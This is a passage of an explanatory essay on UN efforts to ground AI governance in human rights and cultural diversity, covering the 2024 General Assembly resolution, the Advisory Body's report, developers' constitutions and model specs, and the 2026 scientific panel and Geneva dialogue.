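One reason is that the text offered most of them something. Thomas-Greenfield told the Associated Press that developing countries "want to know that this technology will be available" to them. The sponsors had promoted the draft in similar terms a week before its adoption. The *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), mentions human rights once, at the end of a list of desirable qualities, and devotes far more space to poverty, health and access to technology.

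The resolution's vagueness also helped it win support, as China's position illustrates. Eight months before the adoption, China had issued rules that forbid generative AI from producing content that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image. A ban on damaging the national image would probably fail human rights law's necessity test for limits on speech. China could nevertheless sponsor the resolution and describe its rules as one of the "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches" in paragraph 6. The resolution doesn't make anyone responsible for showing that such rules violate paragraph 5.

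The criticism that governments reached consensus by keeping the resolution vague is about half right. The principle in paragraph 5 is fairly clear, and it remained in the text after negotiations with governments that had reasons to dislike it. But the sponsors gave up, or never sought, any means of applying it.

### From the resolution to companies

The Assembly cannot give orders to companies. In paragraph 9 it "encourages the private sector" to obey the applicable law and to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. These 31 principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, are also soft law. Under them, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and people whose rights a company harms should have a remedy.

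To respect human rights, a company first commits publicly to doing so. It then carries out "due diligence", which means looking for ways its products could harm people's rights, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. An AI developer might test whether its model gives worse legal advice in Bengali than in English, correct any problem and publish the results.

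Principle 12 holds companies to the Universal Declaration, the two covenants of 1966 and the core labour conventions, regardless of which treaties their own governments have ratified. An American developer should therefore consider the right to work, and a Chinese developer should consider freedom of expression, even though neither government has ratified the covenant that covers the right in question.

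UNESCO's paragraph on exports left open what a company should do when local law conflicts with human rights. Under Principle 23, the company should obey the law but look for ways to honour the rights as far as it can. Suppose a government demands the names of users who ask a chatbot about leaving their religion. A company that foresaw this could avoid storing the conversations. Otherwise, it could challenge the order in court or leave the market. The principle gives companies a direction, but a determined government can block each of these options.

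To apply its findings in training, even a careful company must write down how the model should respond, train it on examples of such responses or on ratings that reward them, and test the result. Neither the resolution nor the Guiding Principles describes this process.

### Developers' use of human rights texts

The best-known attempt at that step came before the resolution, in May 2023, when the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution" for its model Claude, a list of principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration. During training, the model criticized and revised its own answers using a principle, and later chose which of two answers better fit a principle. Further training made the ​preferred kind of answer more likely. One principle was to choose the response that most discouraged torture, slavery and cruelty.

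Anthropic chose the Declaration because people from different legal and cultural backgrounds had drafted it and, by the company's account, every UN member had ratified it at least in part. "Ratified" was imprecise, since states ratify treaties and the Declaration is a resolution. The company also included principles for choosing the response least likely to offend a non-Western cultural tradition. The model applied one principle at a time from an unranked list. An accurate answer about daughters' inheritance might do well under a principle on equality and badly under one on offence, and the list had no rule like UNESCO's paragraph 65 for deciding which should prevail.

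The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 replaced the list with a long explanation of the character and judgement the company wants Claude to have. It names privacy, equal treatment and political and religious freedom among the values Claude should weigh, in no particular order. These overlap with the Declaration, but a value to be weighed is weaker than a right that others may limit only for set reasons. The constitution also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, which is close to the warning about homogenization that governments removed from UNESCO's draft.

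OpenAI mentions human rights more directly. A 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, calls human safety and human rights paramount to OpenAI's mission and rules out using the models for genocide, torture or mass surveillance. These documents show that human rights language can enter a model's instructions, but not that UN resolutions put it there.

### Human rights as a standard for alignment

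Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals or values it should have, which leaves open whose values those are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that people will continue to disagree about morality, and that it would be wrong for developers to impose the theory they happen to believe. He argued that they should look for principles that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". Gabriel offered human rights as a candidate, since a Muslim, a Confucian and a secular liberal may all condemn torture without agreeing on why. He also considered choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society, and combining people's views through a fair procedure such as voting.

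The UN texts are limited evidence for the argument, even though nearly every government has repeatedly accepted their human rights language. Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful. When a government lets a resolution pass because it wants access to technology, its agreement is closer to a truce. People who invoke rights against their own governments, like the groups behind the *Asian Human Rights Charter*, are better evidence.

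The main objection is that human rights standards resolve too few of the questions a chatbot faces. Most requests, such as how to tell a parent about a divorce, raise no rights issue that would determine the answer. Where rights do matter, they can conflict. A request for a satire of a prophet, for example, involves both free expression and the safety of a religious minority. Human rights law handles such conflicts with tests of necessity and proportionality, but those tests are meant for laws and for courts that can hear evidence, while a model must respond within seconds, with information from only one side. A company that refuses to write the satire also has not banned it, so rules made for states do not fully fit companies.

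Gabriel's later work focuses more on procedure. In *A matter of principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling criticized two common targets for alignment, following users' intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argued that both were incomplete and that neither could be justified to everyone an AI system affects. They proposed aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes. Although human rights were not their target, a bare list of rights can also be criticized as incomplete.

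A fair process still needs limits, because a majority could follow every rule of procedure and vote to keep women ignorant of their inheritance. It is more defensible to use human rights as a boundary and let people decide by fair procedures what AI should do within it. This allows representation and discretion but not exemption. Someone must still decide where the boundary lies in a particular case, and at present that is usually the company that trained the model.

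## The Advisory Body's 2024 report and the UN forums that followed

The High-level Advisory Body on AI was mainly concerned that when a company decides how human rights apply to its chatbot's answers, most of the people affected have no say. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the body for twelve months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They included people from governments, companies and civil society, and one of the two co-chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google.

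The members described *Governing AI for humanity*, their final United Nations report, as a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full. They did not record who disagreed with what, so the inclusion of Chinese, Russian and Saudi experts among the members does not show that those experts accept any particular sentence about human rights.

The members made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
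- a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network of centres for training and technical help
- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI training data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat

The Advisory Body decided against recommending an international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce. In its view, nobody had yet made the case for one, and member states had little interest in an expensive new organization.

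The standards exchange involves values as well as technical questions. Engineers may define a fair lending system as one that approves men and women at the same rate, or as one that is wrong about each equally often, and the two definitions can conflict. The members found no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency, and complained that standards bodies rarely take human rights into account. They proposed a shared register of definitions and a place to debate them. They also wanted people from different cultures to help write safety standards, because what counts as safe depends partly on context.

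### Human rights as the foundation

The Advisory Body set out five guiding principles in an interim report in December 2023. The fifth is that governments should anchor AI governance in the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals. The members then asked for comments and received more than 250 written submissions. Over 500 experts took part in their meetings on particular subjects.

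The Advisory Body's members reported that Principle 5 "garnered the strongest support across all sectors of stakeholders", including governments, companies, academics and civil society. They concluded that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance and that this commitment applies to all seven recommendations.

The consultation shows that people in quite different lines of work who follow UN policy on AI favour basing it on human rights. Companies apparently did not object, though they could have. But the participants volunteered or were invited, so they are not a representative sample of the world's population. The members also gave no figures for the level of support, either overall or by region.

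It is also unclear which part of Principle 5 its supporters endorsed, since it combines three things. A government that cares most about sovereignty could back it because the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, while one that cares most about growth could back it because of the development goals. The members overstated agreement elsewhere too, describing resolution 78/265 as "unanimously adopted" when the General Assembly had adopted it without a vote.

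### Culture as a risk, a gap and an aim

The Advisory Body classified the risks of AI by who or what might suffer harm. Under society, it listed harm to cultural diversity, such as "homogeneity", and to "values and norms", whether ethical, moral, cultural or legal. This revives the concern about homogenization that governments removed from UNESCO's draft. The Advisory Body did not say which norms deserve protection, a weakness its list shares with the preamble to UNESCO's Recommendation.

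The members distinguished the misuse of data, such as breaches of privacy, from "missing" data, meaning that large parts of the world barely appear in AI training data. In health care, about half of the leading datasets came from a dozen organizations, ten of them in North America. A diagnostic system trained on such data may work less well for patients in Nairobi or Dhaka, who would then miss out on a tool that could have helped them.

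To correct this, the proposed data framework would set out principles for training data that promote cultural and linguistic diversity, establish common standards for recording where data come from, and create ways to share data fairly. The members also wanted more transparency about the cultural and linguistic make-up of training data, which would let buyers see whether a model described as global was trained mostly on American text.

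One proposed way to share data is a data trust. People pool their data and set the terms of use, and trustees control access on those terms. The contributors keep their legal rights. For example, speakers of a small language could let a university train a speech recognition system on their recordings but refuse to share them with a police force. This would give a community some control over how AI represents it, which is more than the General Assembly's resolutions offer.

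The framework would rely on model contracts and need not be binding law. It would not create new rights over data or "prescribe how existing rights apply internationally". The global fund could pay for related work, such as small models that train farmers in their own language. The members estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023.

### When a cultural norm conflicts with a right

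The main text of the Advisory Body's report contains no rule for such a conflict. In discussing children, the members asked for AI content in many languages that is "culturally appropriate for non-English-speaking children". A school tutoring system that uses local stories and names could meet this request. But a ministry could decide that telling girls the legal minimum age of marriage is culturally inappropriate. The members called for respect for children's rights in the same passage, but did not say whether those rights or cultural appropriateness should prevail.

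Their general position suggests that the girls should get the information, because it puts human rights at the centre of AI governance and treats culture as one of several things that governance should protect. But this is an inference from the structure of the argument. Paragraph 65 of UNESCO's Recommendation supports the same conclusion more firmly, because it gives human rights precedence over custom.

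The members left room for states' discretion, calling global governance of all aspects of AI "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests and priorities diverge. They also reported that many people they consulted wanted the UN to coordinate existing initiatives while taking account of "diverse values across different cultures, languages and regions". That phrase does not make respect for human rights a condition, although the preceding point in the same list bases the dialogue on them.

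### The 118 countries

The Advisory Body's best-known finding is that seven countries took part in all seven of the non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries took part in none. The seven countries were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The initiatives included the principles agreed by the OECD and the G20 in 2019, the drafting of a Council of Europe treaty, and declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

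Those 118 include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They include only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group, which also includes the United States, Australia and Türkiye.

The total depends partly on which initiatives the members chose. One was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven countries. The members left out regional initiatives and did not count a state that took part only through the European Union or the African Union. All 118 countries also had a say in the General Assembly's two AI resolutions as UN members. But a different sample probably would not close a gap as wide as 48 of 54 against none of 29.

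The Advisory Body objected to the procedure, whereas people who call AI ethics Western usually object to its content. It proposed involving more countries but did not propose different values, so both universalists and critics of Western dominance can support the proposal. There is also a practical argument for this, because the members expected that any red lines governments might agree on for AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, would be enforceable only with worldwide support.

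However, giving a government a seat does not ensure that every culture in its territory is represented. An ambassador may represent a state with dozens of languages and have instructions to promote only one. The Advisory Body partly addressed this objection by asking for civil society and marginalized groups to take part. It said less about what should happen if the participants still disagree. Its members drew hope from their own experience that "diversity need not lead to discord", but they were individuals who did not have to defend a national position.

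### Did experts outside the West worry about different things?

The Advisory Body also had evidence on how views differ by region. In May 2024 UN staff surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries, including 175 nationals of countries in the Western group and 173 nationals of other countries. The experts rated their concern, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that each of 14 harms would become much more serious or widespread within 18 months. The table gives average ratings for seven of these harms.

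| Harm | Western group | All others | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.23 | 4.03 | 4.13 |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 | 3.93 |
| Discrimination | 3.79 | 3.98 | 4.24 | 4.17 | 3.74 |
| States' use of AI against individuals, such as mass surveillance | 3.80 | 3.85 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 3.57 |
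| Human rights violations | 3.70 | 3.86 | 4.08 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 3.53 | 3.88 | 4.03 | 3.71 | 3.87 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about 12 of the 14 harms, but mostly by small margins. The widest gap, 0.35 points, was over inaccurate information in fields such as medicine. The average rating for human rights violations was also higher outside the West, so these results don't support the idea that human rights are a mainly Western concern.

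The regional figures also show that "non-Western" is too broad a category to be very informative. African and Latin American respondents were more worried about human rights violations than Western respondents, while those from the Asia-Pacific group were less worried. The difference between Latin America and Asia-Pacific was 0.59 points, more than three times the difference between the West and everyone else.

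The survey has limits. Only 30 respondents were Latin American or Caribbean, and the organizers recruited largely through UN networks. They also asked about expected harms rather than values, so an expert who expects few violations may think that rights are safe or may not care much about them.

### Criticism of the report

Global Partners Digital, which had worked closely with the Advisory Body throughout the year, criticized its final report in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024). It complained that the interim report had promised an ambitious intervention, but the final one felt more like a "plug-in" to existing arrangements. The members now put less weight on getting countries to apply the same norms and more on general cooperation. Global Partners Digital considered this a mistake, because harmonizing norms on the basis of human rights is central to the UN's mission. It wanted the UN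 to build its capacity to monitor risks and harmonize standards before helping more countries get access to AI. It also feared that a central AI office would give outside groups fewer ways to influence decisions.

The members had anticipated part of this. They wrote that functions such as monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and admitted that they had hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition". This reasonably answers anyone who wanted an enforcement agency, but Global Partners Digital was asking only for agreement on what existing human rights standards require of AI. The UN could work on that without a new treaty.

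The demand to put standards before access is harder to defend. A country without its own AI already uses foreign systems, and it needs trained people to judge whether those systems respect its citizens' rights.

### The Global Digital Compact and the new bodies

Governments acted quickly on two of the seven recommendations. On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, member states decided to establish a scientific panel and start a global dialogue on AI governance. They also linked human oversight of technology to "the full enjoyment of human rights".

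UN member states needed almost another year to agree on the details. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets them out. Member states adopted it without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. It reviews existing research and reports once a year, but its reports must be "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. Neither may deal with military AI.

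Human rights are less prominent in the resolution than in the Advisory Body's proposal. In the proposal, a stated purpose of the dialogue was to share practices that further "respect, protection and fulfilment of all human rights". In the resolution, the dialogue's main purposes are sustainable development and closing the digital divide. Human rights are one of seven listed subjects, and AI's cultural and linguistic implications fall under another. The resolution does not specify how the two subjects relate, and it does not provide for the data framework, the recommendation with the most to offer on culture.

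Delegates emphasized different things when they adopted it. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, Iraq's representative stressed "sovereignty, equity and transparency", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, mentioned AI's effects on societies and human rights.

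The agreement ended in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European states voted in favour. Less than two years earlier, the United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI. Its 2026 vote opposed one part of the new UN process and does not show that it had changed its mind about human rights. Two American and two Chinese experts sit on the panel.

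### The scientific panel's first report

The panel, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July 2026. Its seven subject areas include human rights and "cultural and individual flourishing". A full report is due in 2027.

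The panel found that AI developers and testers cover only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. It cited an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations needed for meaningful inclusion in AI. If that is right, AI probably still serves many languages badly because developers and funders have neglected them, rather than because material is lacking.

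The panel also reported that AI models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English. This makes language a matter of equal protection as well as cultural identity. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from helping a fraudster in English may fail in a local language, leaving its speakers more exposed. As an example, the panel said that safeguards designed elsewhere may not recognize a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and messages in local languages.

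The panel reported that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. It warned that this concentration could make cultures and knowledge more alike, and that countries which depend on foreign models may have little say over the standards and safeguards in the AI they use, or over how well it suits local conditions.

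One partial solution is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numerical settings the model learned in training. A university can download such a model and train it further on local texts, and the developer cannot later withdraw it. But the panel noted that further training can also weaken or remove safeguards. A ministry could therefore train a model in the local language and also train it not to mention women's inheritance rights. Further training can support a legitimate claim for representation or implement an exemption from human rights, and the developer cannot monitor which purpose it serves.

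The panel was less careful with the figure of 118 countries. It credited the figure to the UN's trade and development agency and described those countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That claim is broader than the Advisory Body's count of seven initiatives can support.

The panel's reports may not prescribe policy, so it can document that a model gives women worse information in one language than in another, but it cannot tell a government or company to correct the problem. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, has been blunter with developers, warning in February 2026 that those who build models without understanding fundamental social and ethical principles risk creating "Frankenstein's monster", according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*.

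### The Geneva session of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations had promoted it as the first time that "every country has a seat at the table of AI". More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, so in terms of attendance it made substantial progress towards the Advisory Body's goal.

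Delegations agreed less on values. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns examined the delegations' statements and concluded that jurisdictions are divided over the need for a global approach based on human rights. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in their joint statement. Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure also did not refer to human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law".

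That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. A delegation with a few minutes to speak may leave out human rights because it has other priorities, and Japan and China had both sponsored the March 2024 resolution, which demands respect for those rights. The silence is still informative, because each delegation in Geneva chose its own words and many did not mention human rights. In 2024 governments had to negotiate a common text, so those that cared about human rights could insist on including them.

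Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 but added a reference to human rights in its own statement, while Japan, a G7 member that took part in all seven of the initiatives the Advisory Body sampled, did not mention them. The division is therefore not between the West and the rest. A joint statement by a bloc as large as the Group of 77 is also a poor guide to what its members think, because it contains only what all of them will accept.

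The scholars identified access to AI, and the ability of governments to set conditions on that access, as the subjects most likely to produce commitments. Developing countries have asked for this since the first General Assembly resolution, and it fits the UN's work on development. But a government can use the computing power it receives either to offer medical advice in a neglected language or to monitor the people who speak it.

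The next session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments that left human rights out of their statements in Geneva will then have to say whether they want human rights in an agreed text.
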